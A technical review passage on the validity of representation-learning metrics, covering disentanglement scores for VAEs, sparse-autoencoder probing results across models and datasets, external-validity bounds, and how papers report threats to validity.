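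The first two rows have the same ratio m ÷ n, but their noise floors differ by a factor of more than ten. The third row passes the rule despite having a much higher noise floor than the second, which fails. The number of samples, n, matters most because the number of latents, m, enters the formula only through its logarithm. Joshi and colleagues illustrate their rule with four ratios from 0.1 to 1, but the values they give for the formula all correspond to ten latents. When m is fixed, n and m ÷ n change together, so these values cannot be used to tell which of the two matters.

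Joshi and colleagues' broader warning is sound, because evaluations of language models often use a few hundred labelled examples, and an MCC of 0.24 could then be only noise. But the formula is too rough to use as a correction. For noise at a ratio of 0.5, they observed an MCC of about 0.83, while the formula with ten latents gives 0.48. They attribute the gap to approximations that are inaccurate with few latents and samples. It is safer to follow their other recommendation and report the score of a null control with the same numbers of latents, samples and factors.

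DCI can also give noise scores well above zero. Carbonneau and colleagues tested it on 20,000 samples of eight random latents, using a linear probe, and both disentanglement and completeness exceeded 0.3. The probe's penalty on large coefficients sets some of them to zero and leaves others slightly above zero. DCI converts the remaining coefficients into shares, so a latent with only one nonzero coefficient looks perfectly specialised, even if that coefficient is tiny and accidental. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI behaved well on noise in large samples, which suggests that the size of the penalty matters.

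### Earlier critiques

Doubts about these metrics arose soon after the metrics were introduced. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed one case in which the DCI score seems too low and another in which it seems too high. In the first, each of 11 latents has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Most people would call that nearly disentangled, but the score is 0.6. In the second, there are two latents, the first ten times as important as the second, and the score is 0.957 although only the first is really informative. The second case is less damaging because Eastwood and Williams deliberately gave little weight to latents that predict nothing.

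Of the five metrics that Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined, only MIG passed both of their tests. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, then found a problem with MIG. Suppose colour and shape can each be predicted from one latent with 75% accuracy, and a second latent is noise. If the second latent changes so that shape can be predicted from it with 70% accuracy, the representation is closer to having one latent per factor, but MIG, DCI and SAP all fall. They also point out that most metrics check latents one at a time and so miss information that is spread over several. For example, if a factor is 1 exactly when two binary latents differ, neither latent alone gives any information about the factor, but together they determine it.

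These flaws affect which model a researcher would choose. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly and were sometimes reversed, even between metrics meant to measure the same property. In 2018, researchers could take a metric's similarity to DCI as evidence that it measured disentanglement. These studies weaken that inference because they show that DCI is one of several measures that disagree.

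### When a link to another metric helps

A link between metrics is good evidence when someone has proved it under stated conditions and tested what happens when those conditions fail. Eastwood and colleagues do the first of these in *DCI-ES*. They prove that if there are as many latents as factors, disentanglement and completeness are both 1, and a linear probe predicts the factors perfectly, then each latent is a copy of one factor, up to its sign. For nonlinear probes they prove a weaker result, in which each latent may be a stretched or squashed version of its factor. That result also requires a latent's importance to be zero only when the probe doesn't use it.

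They then explain that this last condition can fail when an importance measure averages a latent's effect on performance. A latent that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can then get an importance of zero even though the probe depends on it. They acknowledge that the measure in their own experiments may have this defect, so readers can tell which of their results the proof covers.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, derive a metric from a logical definition, such as "each output depends on only one factor", without relying on an older metric. They replace "equals" with a distance, "and" with addition, and "for all" with a sum or a maximum. They prove that if the resulting number is 0, the representation satisfies the definition. This ties the score to the defined property, though people can still disagree about whether the definition captures what they mean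 by disentanglement.

Both sets of proofs concern perfect scores, which trained networks almost never get. FGD also agrees with DCI at 1 when the encoder is linear and invertible, but that doesn't help a researcher compare 0.13 with 0.19. Imperfect scores need an empirical test. A researcher could generate artificial tables in which each known factor produces several columns, train VAEs on them, and calculate both FGD and DCI. The first tables would have one column per factor and independent factors, as the proposition requires. Later tables would add columns to each group, make some of them negatively correlated, and introduce correlations between groups. If FGD and DCI ranked the VAEs in nearly the same order until the correlations became strong, researchers would know roughly which real tables FGD suits. If the rankings already differed on the first tables, as the three-feature example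 suggests they might, FGD would need a justification that doesn't rely on DCI.

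## External validity: what a few benchmarks can show

Researchers usually test a method on a few datasets and then describe the result as if it applied to many more. External validity is the extent to which the result does apply beyond what was tested. For representation scores, that includes other models, layers and tasks as well as other datasets. This table shows what two studies sampled.

| What could vary | Roy and colleagues | Chanin's main tests |
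|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Four tables and dSprites | 2 to 113 labelled text datasets for each probe-based score |
| Factors | Three to five feature groups per dataset | Labels such as language or profession |
| Model family | Five types of VAE, one penalty setting each | Gemma 2 |
| Size | Ten latents | Two billion parameters |
| Layer | The latent layer | Layer 12 |
| Tasks | Predicting a label with logistic regression | Six SAEBench evaluations |

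A study can be broad in one respect and narrow in others. The Gemma experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cover 113 probing tasks but only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer for their main experiments. If that layer is unusual, both sets of results could be misleading in the same way.

### One dataset for all images

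dSprites is the only image dataset in Roy and colleagues' comparison of tables with images. It differs from the tables in many ways at once. Its inputs are pixels, its pictures are synthetic, its factors are independent by construction, and a calculation instead of an expert sorted its features into groups. Any of these could have raised its Modularity, and a single dataset cannot show which one did.

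Roy and colleagues say that readers should treat their findings about images as "dSprites-domain" findings until someone checks them on other datasets, and they suggest 3DShapes, MPI3D and CelebA. The first two would help less than CelebA because their factors are also independent, as Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Only CelebA, a collection of face photographs, would separate the effect of using pixels from the effect of independent factors.

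With one image dataset, it is also impossible to measure how much image datasets differ from each other. The standard VAE's Modularity was 0.167 on dSprites and averaged 0.087 on tables, with a standard deviation of 0.055 among the networks trained on tables. If image datasets varied as much as that, the standard error of the difference between one image dataset and four tables would be

0.055 × √(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.061

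The gap of 0.080 is only 1.3 times this standard error, so it could easily be due to the researchers' choice of datasets. Results seem to vary across image datasets, since the β-VAE beat the standard VAE on only some of those in the same researchers' 2025 study.

Roy and colleagues say they left out time series, tables with very many columns, and columns with very many categories, such as postcodes. Credit Default contains six months of bills, but the networks treat these as ordinary columns with no order. The study also didn't test common uses of these VAEs, such as filling in missing values.

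The five VAE types rank differently on different kinds of data, more so for some scores than for others. The next table shows the rank correlation between their order on tabular data and their order on dSprites, calculated from each type's average scores. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Score | Highest on tables | Highest on dSprites | Rank correlation |
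|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Effect Strength (CES) | DIP-VAE-II | Standard and DIP-VAE-II | 0.87 |
| Specificity | Standard | FactorVAE | 0.72 |
| Feature-group disentanglement (FGD) | β-VAE | Standard | 0.30 |
| Modularity | β-VAE | Standard | −0.20 |
| MIG | Standard | β-VAE | −0.60 |

On Modularity, the β-VAE ranks first on tables and last on dSprites. Roy and colleagues advise against choosing a VAE for tables based on its results on images, and the three disentanglement scores fit that advice better than CES does. But with only five types of VAE, a correlation would have to be exactly 1 or −1 to be statistically significant. The averages also don't show whether the ranking changes just as much from one table to another. If it does, the difference between tables and images would not explain the change.

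### The coverage bound

A short calculation shows how little a handful of datasets can establish. Suppose a finding fails on a share p of all datasets, and a researcher draws k of them at random. The probability that the finding holds on all k is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Datasets (k) | Example | Upper bound on the failure rate |
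|---|---|---|
| 1 | dSprites | 95% |
| 2 | SCR or TPP in SAEBench | 78% |
| 4 | Roy and colleagues' tables | 53% |
| 5 | All of Roy and colleagues' datasets | 45% |
| 113 | sae-probes | 2.6% |

The β-VAE had a lower CES than the standard VAE on all four tables. Even if the four were a random sample, the opposite could be true of up to 53% of tables. If a finding holds on only four datasets out of five, that upper bound rises to 66%. Getting it down to 10% takes 29 datasets with no exceptions.

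Researchers choose benchmark datasets that are free, clean, labelled and already used by others, rather than sampling at random. Any bound they calculate on the failure rate therefore applies, at best, to datasets of that sort. Suppose a fifth of all tables are time series, and a researcher tests a result on 113 random tables of other kinds and it holds on all of them. The failure rate among those other kinds is at most 2.6%, with 95% confidence, but if the result fails on every time series, the overall rate could be as high as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.026, or 22%. Testing more tables of the same kinds would not reveal the failures on time series.

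The number of datasets can also overstate the amount of evidence. Some of the 113 probing tasks look like single categories from a larger set, such as whether a place is in Manhattan or whether an athlete plays basketball. Similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If the 113 tasks provided only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, the bound would be 9.5%. Each row of the first table also has its own k, so running 113 tasks on one layer of one model still samples only one model.

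### From simulated to real images

Disentanglement researchers have tested transfer directly. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) built a robotic arm that moved printed objects in front of cameras. They took over a million photographs covering every combination of seven factors, including colour, shape, size and the arm's two joints. They also made two simulated versions of the scene, one realistic and one simplified, and trained 270 VAEs on the three datasets.

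Networks trained on simulated pictures did poorly on the photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports how much scores dropped on the same photographs. A β-TC-VAE scored 0.58 on them when trained on photographs and 0.36 when trained on simulated pictures. The paper's own method, DEAR, fell from 0.96 to 0.49, and its lead shrank from 0.38 to 0.13.

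The choice of method and settings transferred better than the trained networks. Gondal and colleagues picked the combination that scored best in simulation, retrained it on the photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen combination. Their pick was better 72% of the time when it came from the realistic simulation and 78% when it came from the simple one. In a similar test across different image datasets, Locatello and colleagues got only 59.3%. Gondal and colleagues' figures may be higher because their three datasets all showed the same scene with the same seven independent factors.

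There is also evidence that disentanglement itself helps with transfer. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes a study of 1,080 models in which disentanglement scores were good predictors of performance on data unlike the training data. The tests included factor values missing from training and a switch from simulated to real pictures.

### Sparse autoencoders on new tasks

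The 113 tasks in sae-probes come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes. They deliberately included hard tasks, such as recognising which headlines had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe, chose the best using validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

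Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found SAE probes ahead on only 2.2% of their datasets and suggest that the earlier dataset, which they did not have access to, may have been such a case. They also offer an explanation based on internal validity, which is that Bricken and colleagues combined information from all the tokens in a passage using a method that suits SAE latents better than ordinary activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same for SAE probes only, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

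They then changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression generalized better to the changed data than SAE probes did. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", does not specify a language.

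In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task with practical importance. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). Linear probes on the ordinary activations were almost perfect even on different datasets with new jailbreaks. Probes on about 20 SAE latents fit the training data and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

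Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team acknowledges that the comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAEs. They had used SAEs to find misleading formatting cues in the data, and removing those cues may have helped the linear probes.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere. They reasoned partly that no single failure was decisive, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs best, but that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The argument is reasonable, but the failures overlap, since Kantamneni and colleagues' main results and DeepMind's both come from layer 20 of a version of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from or based on Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues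 also repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, which probing tasks don't measure.

### Other models, layers and domains

Some recent studies vary the model more systematically. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether latents' descriptions still apply when a text's language, script or wording changes. It covers every layer of Gemma-3-27B and repeats the main analyses on two smaller Gemma 3 models and on Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs had a different design and size. The breakdown of effects held at all three Gemma sizes and was qualitatively similar on Llama. It also held when the researchers changed the number of latents and the sparsity on the largest model. The study covers only two model families, but these checks rule out many ways the result could depend on one setup.

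*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is broader, with 27 SAEs for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. It measures how the set of active latents shifts when a prompt changes. For each of the 1,000 prompts, adding context or wrapping the prompt in other text had a larger effect than small edits, averaged across the SAEs. If k counts prompts, it is 1,000 and the bound is 0.3%, at least for prompts of the 12 kinds tested. But an average can hide exceptions, so this result doesn't show how many of the 27 SAEs follow the pattern.

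SAE collections now exist for newer models too. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a laboratory report, covers models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds SAEs for three Qwen3 models, cites such collections as evidence that interpretable features emerge consistently across architectures. That claim is weaker if "interpretable" means a high autointerpretability score, since Heap and colleagues got high scores from networks with random weights. Finding interpretable latents in many models also doesn't show that the best SAE design for one model is best for another.

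The subject of the text also affects both autointerpretability scores and explained variance. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with the same number of latents. They would probably do worse on general text, which was not in their training data, so researchers who rank SAEs by explained variance need to specify the text they used.

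There is less evidence from domains other than language and images. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied SAEs to a network that had learned a simple task by trial and error. The SAEs found interpretable features, but many of their latents never activated.

### Predicting where a finding will fail

Researchers can support a general claim by testing more datasets, or by finding out why a result occurs and using that to predict where it will not. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the "living room" latent depended on English words, so they could predict that it would respond less to other languages. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version.

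*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes, more generally, that SAEs do badly on unfamiliar data because they fail on new combinations of known concepts. An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one step, whereas sparse coding searches for the best latents for each input separately. In an artificial example, sparse coding recovered the true latents and an SAE did not. If this is right, SAE probes should lose the most accuracy where familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

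Roy and colleagues also attribute the tables' low Modularity to correlated columns. They include correlations both within and between groups, but only those between groups should have this effect. Suppose a table has two groups of one column each, and the columns, a and b, have equal variance and a positive correlation. The data vary most along a + b, and the other direction is a − b. If a VAE learns these two directions, each latent responds equally to both groups and has a concentration of 0. But if a and b belong to the same group and the table has another group unrelated to them, both latents respond only to the group containing a and b and have a concentration of 1.

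Träuble and colleagues tested the effect of correlation in image datasets while keeping everything else the same. They took datasets with independent factors and sampled images so that two factors rose and fell together. In 3DShapes, for example, larger objects appeared at larger viewing angles. Smaller values of a parameter σ made the correlation stronger. For each dataset and value of σ, they trained 180 VAEs and measured how strongly the two factors were linked through shared latents.

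| Dataset and correlated factors | No correlation | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: size and viewing angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, while the median for the other pairs of factors barely changed. Träuble and colleagues attribute the rise to the VAE's training objective, which assumes that latents are independent. If one latent tracked size and another tracked viewing angle, the model would assign probability to combinations that never occur in the data, such as a large object at a small angle. They prove that a VAE with independent latents can fit correlated data perfectly only if its latents mix the factors.

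This supports the direction of the effect in Roy and colleagues' explanation, but not its size. The same σ raised entanglement by 0.30 on 3DShapes and by only 0.06 on dSprites, so the strength of a correlation doesn't determine how much harm it does. Standard disentanglement metrics, which are calculated over all the factors, also didn't show the problem. Modularity is a similar average, so it might not fall noticeably when only two groups are correlated, though it might fall more on a table where most groups are. The measurements also differ, since Träuble and colleagues predicted factors from latents, whereas Modularity comes from perturbing the inputs.

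The mechanism only partly fits Roy and colleagues' own results. It predicts lower Modularity on tables for every type of VAE, but the β-VAE is an exception. It also predicts the lowest Modularity on the tables with the strongest correlations between groups. The researchers could check this with the networks they have already trained, but they report only averages over the four tables.

A better test would be to shuffle the rows of the Adult table separately for each group of columns, so that a row might combine one person's education with another's occupation. This would remove the correlations between groups but preserve those within them, along with the distribution of every column. If VAEs trained on the shuffled table were no more modular than those trained on the original, correlation between groups could not explain the low Modularity on Adult.

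### The case for narrow benchmarks

Träuble and colleagues could run their experiment only because they used simple synthetic datasets. 3DShapes contains every combination of its factors, so they could choose which combinations the networks saw. Researchers can't do this with census data. Gondal and colleagues needed a purpose-built machine to get the same control over seven factors in photographs.

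Known factors also let researchers check a metric before relying on it, as Chanin did with synthetic features for SAEs. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) checked a toolkit that includes DCI, MIG and SAP by generating representations in which a property was strong, weak or absent and confirming that the scores changed accordingly. They then used the toolkit on representations of real heart scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs), whose true factors are unknown.

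In their results on real data, simple probes predicted the PQ interval, a timing within the heartbeat, much better from the ECG representations than from the scans. This was expected because doctors measure that interval from an ECG, so the result is a useful check on the probes. It is less useful for checking the disentanglement scores, because there is no independent way to know how disentangled a representation of an ECG should be.

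A narrow test can also refute a broad claim. Confirming that a latent detects living rooms in every language would take tests in many languages, but a single French translation was enough to show that it doesn't.

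## Disputes over the four kinds and the value of threats statements

Researchers who agree that a result has a weakness can still disagree about which kind of validity it threatens. The label matters because it affects how they try to fix the weakness. They also disagree about how many kinds of validity there are, and about whether listing threats at the end of a paper does much good.

### Where expert grouping belongs

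Roy and colleagues list their choice of feature groups as a threat to internal validity, but it fits the definition of a threat to construct validity better. Suppose one type of VAE has higher Modularity when an expert groups a table's columns by kind, and another type does when an expert groups them by period. Each grouping applies equally to both networks, so the type of VAE produced the difference in each case, and the choice of grouping changed only what the difference means.

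Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, distinguish bias that systematically misrepresents a single concept, which threatens construct validity, from bias that prevents a causal inference, which threatens internal validity. The second kind arises, for example, when the treatment and control groups differ in something other than the treatment.

This distinction also provides the best defence of Roy and colleagues' choice. In their comparison of tables with dSprites, experts grouped the columns and a calculation grouped the pixels. If the calculation tends to produce groups that raise Modularity, the gap could come from the grouping procedure rather than the kind of data. Campbell and Stanley would have called that instrumentation, a threat to internal validity. Grouping is therefore a problem of construct validity when the researchers compare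 types of VAE on one table, and also of internal validity when they compare tables with images.

A researcher who treats the problem as a threat to internal validity will try to group columns and pixels in the same way, perhaps with one clustering algorithm. That removes the difference in procedure but may produce clusters that nobody can name. A researcher who treats it as a threat to construct validity will ask several experts to sort the columns, which does not remove the difference in procedure. Roy and colleagues ran a comparison with random groups, which neither makes the procedures alike nor brings in several experts.

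Even the scheme's inventors have moved threats from one kind of validity to another. One example is resentful demoralization, in which people in a control group give up because others got something better. Cook and Campbell listed it under internal validity in 1979, but the 2002 book lists it under construct validity.

### Fewer kinds, or different ones

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued for a single concept of validity. He treated evidence about a test's content, its predictions and its results in new settings as evidence of construct validity, because all of it bears on whether the scores support the interpretations and uses people make of them. On this view, it hardly matters how Roy and colleagues classify their grouping problem, since it affects what a Modularity of 0.09 means in any case. A practical drawback is that a researcher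 with only one heading to fill could report a good correlation with human judgment and never think of running a null control.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), which holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Under this definition, validity is a property of the test, not of the conclusions people draw from it, and correlations with other tests cannot establish it.

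Researchers can check the causal condition for representation metrics because they can build representations with chosen properties. When Joshi and colleagues made the true factors almost identical, MCC was close to 1 for both separated and mixed latents. Disentanglement had almost no effect on the score, so MCC fails Borsboom's causal condition on such data. The condition that the attribute exists is harder to check. People use "interpretable" in at least four senses, and if no single attribute underlies them, no score can be a valid measure of interpretability in general, though it could still be valid for one of those senses.

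Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim someone wants to make about an AI system. They separate claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. Solving International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The larger the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. A score that is too weak for an ambitious claim may still support a modest one. For example, an autointerpretability score is fairly direct evidence that a judge can predict a latent's activity on similar passages, but the claim that people understand the latent needs evidence from people.

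Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues divide validity into five separate kinds: content (whether the test covers all relevant cases), criterion (whether it agrees with or predicts an accepted standard), construct, external, and consequential (what happens when people use the results). Consequential validity has no counterpart among the four kinds, but it matters for representation scores. If researchers choose SAEs by autointerpretability score, designers have a reason to favour latents that respond to single words, because those latents are easy to describe. The list omits internal validity. A claim about one system's ability may not need it, but a claim that a training method raised a score does, because that claim is causal.

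Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, an unsigned web page, proposes a different set of five for claims about circuits: construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive. Measurement validity concerns whether the instrument is trustworthy, including whether a real result beats a random baseline. The page gives the example of a score of 0.48 on a test that swaps activity between inputs, which is only slightly better than the 0.44 that random vectors score. Interpretive validity concerns whether the evidence supports the proposed explanation. If switching off one component makes a model worse at a task, the component matters, but the result doesn't show which step of an algorithm it carries out.

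The page presents interpretive validity as a fifth kind added to Cook and Campbell's four, but its list also replaces statistical validity with measurement validity. The new list covers repeated measurement but has no heading for whether a difference between two methods is more than noise. Interpretive validity also overlaps with construct validity as Shadish and colleagues define it, because "this component moves names" is a label for part of the study. The proposal's main advantage is that a researcher who works through it cannot easily forget the baseline.

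### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to respond. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some results were significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. Some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Results that clearly beat chance but do not beat a random network are harder to handle.

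The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies the questions that an explanation should answer, the set of explanations to consider, and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are, and the best explanation is the one with the smallest L. The paper distinguishes four ways to go wrong. Estimation error comes from limited data or an arbitrary choice such as the seed, and roughly matches statistical validity. A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim roughly matches construct validity. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the set fits badly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

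Non-identifiability has no obvious place among the four kinds. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and either can produce the right answer alone. An explanation that includes only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only B. More data of the same sort will never favour one over the other. The researcher can ask different questions, such as what happens when A and B receive conflicting information, or report both explanations.

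The paper also recommends testing each result against explicit alternatives, such as networks with random weights, shuffled labels or randomly rotated activations. If a researcher scores B such alternatives,

p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If all 20 alternatives score lower, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Random rotation would be a useful alternative when testing disentanglement scores. Rotating a VAE's ten latents mixes them without losing information, so a linear probe can do just as well afterwards. Modularity, however, should fall if the original latents were specialised.

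*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of what people understand, so its framework cannot establish that a latent is interpretable if "interpretable" means that a person can grasp it. The framework also does not stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, although it requires them to disclose the choice.

### Whether the kinds have a fixed order

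Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* presents its five kinds of validity as a sequence: construct, measurement, internal, external, and interpretive. Trochim's staircase puts construct validity third, after statistical and internal validity, so at most one of these orders can be the only workable one.

One dependency is mathematical, because a score with reliability r has an expected correlation of at most √r with anything else. If r is 0.04, the limit is 0.2, however carefully the researcher designs the rest of the study. But reliability depends on what the claim is about. Scores for individual latents can be almost pure noise while the average over 1,000 latents is steady, so a researcher comparing whole SAEs may still be able to use the scores.

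The other steps are easier to take out of order. According to the web page, a result that holds across architectures is only noise until someone has made the case for its internal validity. Yet Heap and colleagues found high autointerpretability scores for random networks of several sizes and could not settle the cause, and a general but unexplained finding is different from noise. External evidence can also correct a construct, as Kantamneni and colleagues' French test did for the description of the "living room" latent. Salaudeen and colleagues' description of validation as iterative fits these cases better than a fixed order.

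Mechanistic Validity's rules also conflict with each other. *Dependency Order* recommends starting external tests only once the internal case reaches a tier called "mechanistically supported". But *The Five Validity Types* makes external validity a requirement for that tier, so anyone who followed both could never start the external tests. The same page has a more sensible rule that allows work on several kinds of validity at once, as long as the researcher reports which evidence is missing.

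### Control and realism in synthetic data

*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) distinguishes limitations, which are usually deliberate decisions to narrow a study, from threats, which are usually problems that researchers cannot fully eliminate. Some threats are deliberate trade-offs. For example, a researcher may recruit very similar participants to increase internal validity, even though this reduces external validity.

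Synthetic data involves the same trade-off, since the researcher gains control over the factors but loses realism. Joshi and colleagues built their representations directly from known factors, and they acknowledge that their scheme leaves out discrete factors and encoders with random outputs. Roy and colleagues' study falls outside the scheme for both reasons, because shape in dSprites is discrete and a VAE's latents are random draws. The randomness matters less, because researchers can score the means of the latents, which are not random.

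Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their synthetic data were independent, and argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also tested the same four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, so TopK's lead did not depend on the features being independent. But these results don't show that correlation makes recovery harder, because the benchmark differs from the original data in other ways and all four designs explained more variance on it.

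A compromise is to plant a known factor in real data. A researcher could invent a factor that correlates with education, use it to generate six new columns for the Adult table, and check whether a metric gives a high score to a latent that tracks it. The original columns would keep their real correlations, but the researcher would have ground truth for only one factor, which might be easier to learn than the real ones.

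### What threats sections contain

Software engineers have studied the threats sections common in their field. *Controlled Experiments with Student Participants in Software Engineering* (2017) reports that 91% of the experiment reports it examined discussed external validity, 90% internal validity, 73% construct validity, and 64% statistical validity. About 7% discussed no threats.

Text under a heading about construct validity often covers other topics. Sjøberg and Bergersen analysed the discussions of threats to construct validity in 83 articles reporting experiments with people. They divided the text into 310 segments and judged three-fifths of them to be about something else, most often internal validity. In 40% of the articles, the discussion included no threats to construct validity. Of the 36 articles that defined construct validity, 24 did not follow their own definition.

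These figures depend partly on Sjøberg and Bergersen's narrow definition. For example, they count experimenters' expectations as a threat to internal validity, whereas Shadish and colleagues list them under construct validity. They classified the segments together, so there is no measure of how well two independent readers would agree. But a dispute over terms less easily explains their finding that most authors did not follow their own definitions.

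Authors also rarely cite evidence for the threats they list. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) found that only 31 of 409 mentions of a threat, or 8%, cited evidence for it. *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (Wyrich and Apel, 2024) compares the usual practice to working through a laundry list and calls for researchers to use evidence to decide which threats deserve attention. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Gren, 2018) recommends borrowing methods from psychological testing to examine construct validity in more depth.

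All this evidence comes from software engineering, so interpretability papers may do better or worse. Admitting a threat also does not ensure that a paper's conclusions account for it. Roy and colleagues write that their assumption of equal effects across datasets "appears to be incorrect", but in their conclusion they still rely on the pooled tests to recommend CES for comparing types of VAE.

There is still a good case for threats statements, because readers can check an admitted weakness more easily than a hidden one. Authors need some protection for admitting weaknesses, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, according to the checklist in Korznikov and colleagues' paper. In the same checklist, NeurIPS asks authors how robust their results are when their assumptions fail, which a list of threats doesn't show.

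### Naming, bounding and removing a threat

Threats sections often name a threat, by describing how a conclusion could be wrong, but do not bound or remove it. Bounding a threat means estimating how far it could shift the result, and removing it means changing the study or the claim so that the threat no longer applies.

Roy and colleagues' own figures are enough to bound the threat from pooling. This table gives the β-VAE's CES as a fraction of the standard VAE's.

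| Adult | Bank Marketing | Wine Quality | Credit Default | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 22% | 32% | 54% | 79% |

The β-VAE has the lower CES on all five datasets, so the direction of the difference does not come from pooling. But the reduction ranges from a fifth to almost 100%, and the researchers' pooled effect size describes none of the datasets well. They could remove the threat by reporting the five ratios instead of the pooled figure.

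Removing a threat sometimes changes what a researcher is measuring. Switching from Modularity to CES, for example, removes the concern about the experts' grouping, but CES doesn't measure whether the latents keep the groups apart.

### Three checklists

Three of the recent critiques of representation scores end with practical instructions.

| Checklist | What researchers should do | Stated failing result |
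|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Repeat the scoring with new draws of examples; report the corpus, sampling method, number of draws, explainer and a measure of stability | ICC below 0.5, or overlap between top latents below twice chance |
| Joshi and colleagues | Score a random representation; choose a metric according to whether factors are correlated and how many latents there are | For MCC, more than 0.1 latents per sample |
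| Korznikov and colleagues | Train three partly frozen SAEs on the same data; compare them with the new SAE on each metric, with several seeds if possible | None |

van der Ben and colleagues give the clearest failing results. Their own data fail the ICC test when the draw of examples varies, since the highest of the eight values for four metrics and two models was 0.35. The threshold for overlap is lenient, however. With 240 latents, two top tens that share just one latent already overlap more than twice as much as chance would predict, so a ranking could pass after losing nine of its ten best latents. The ICC test has the opposite problem for comparisons between whole SAEs, which depend only on averages.

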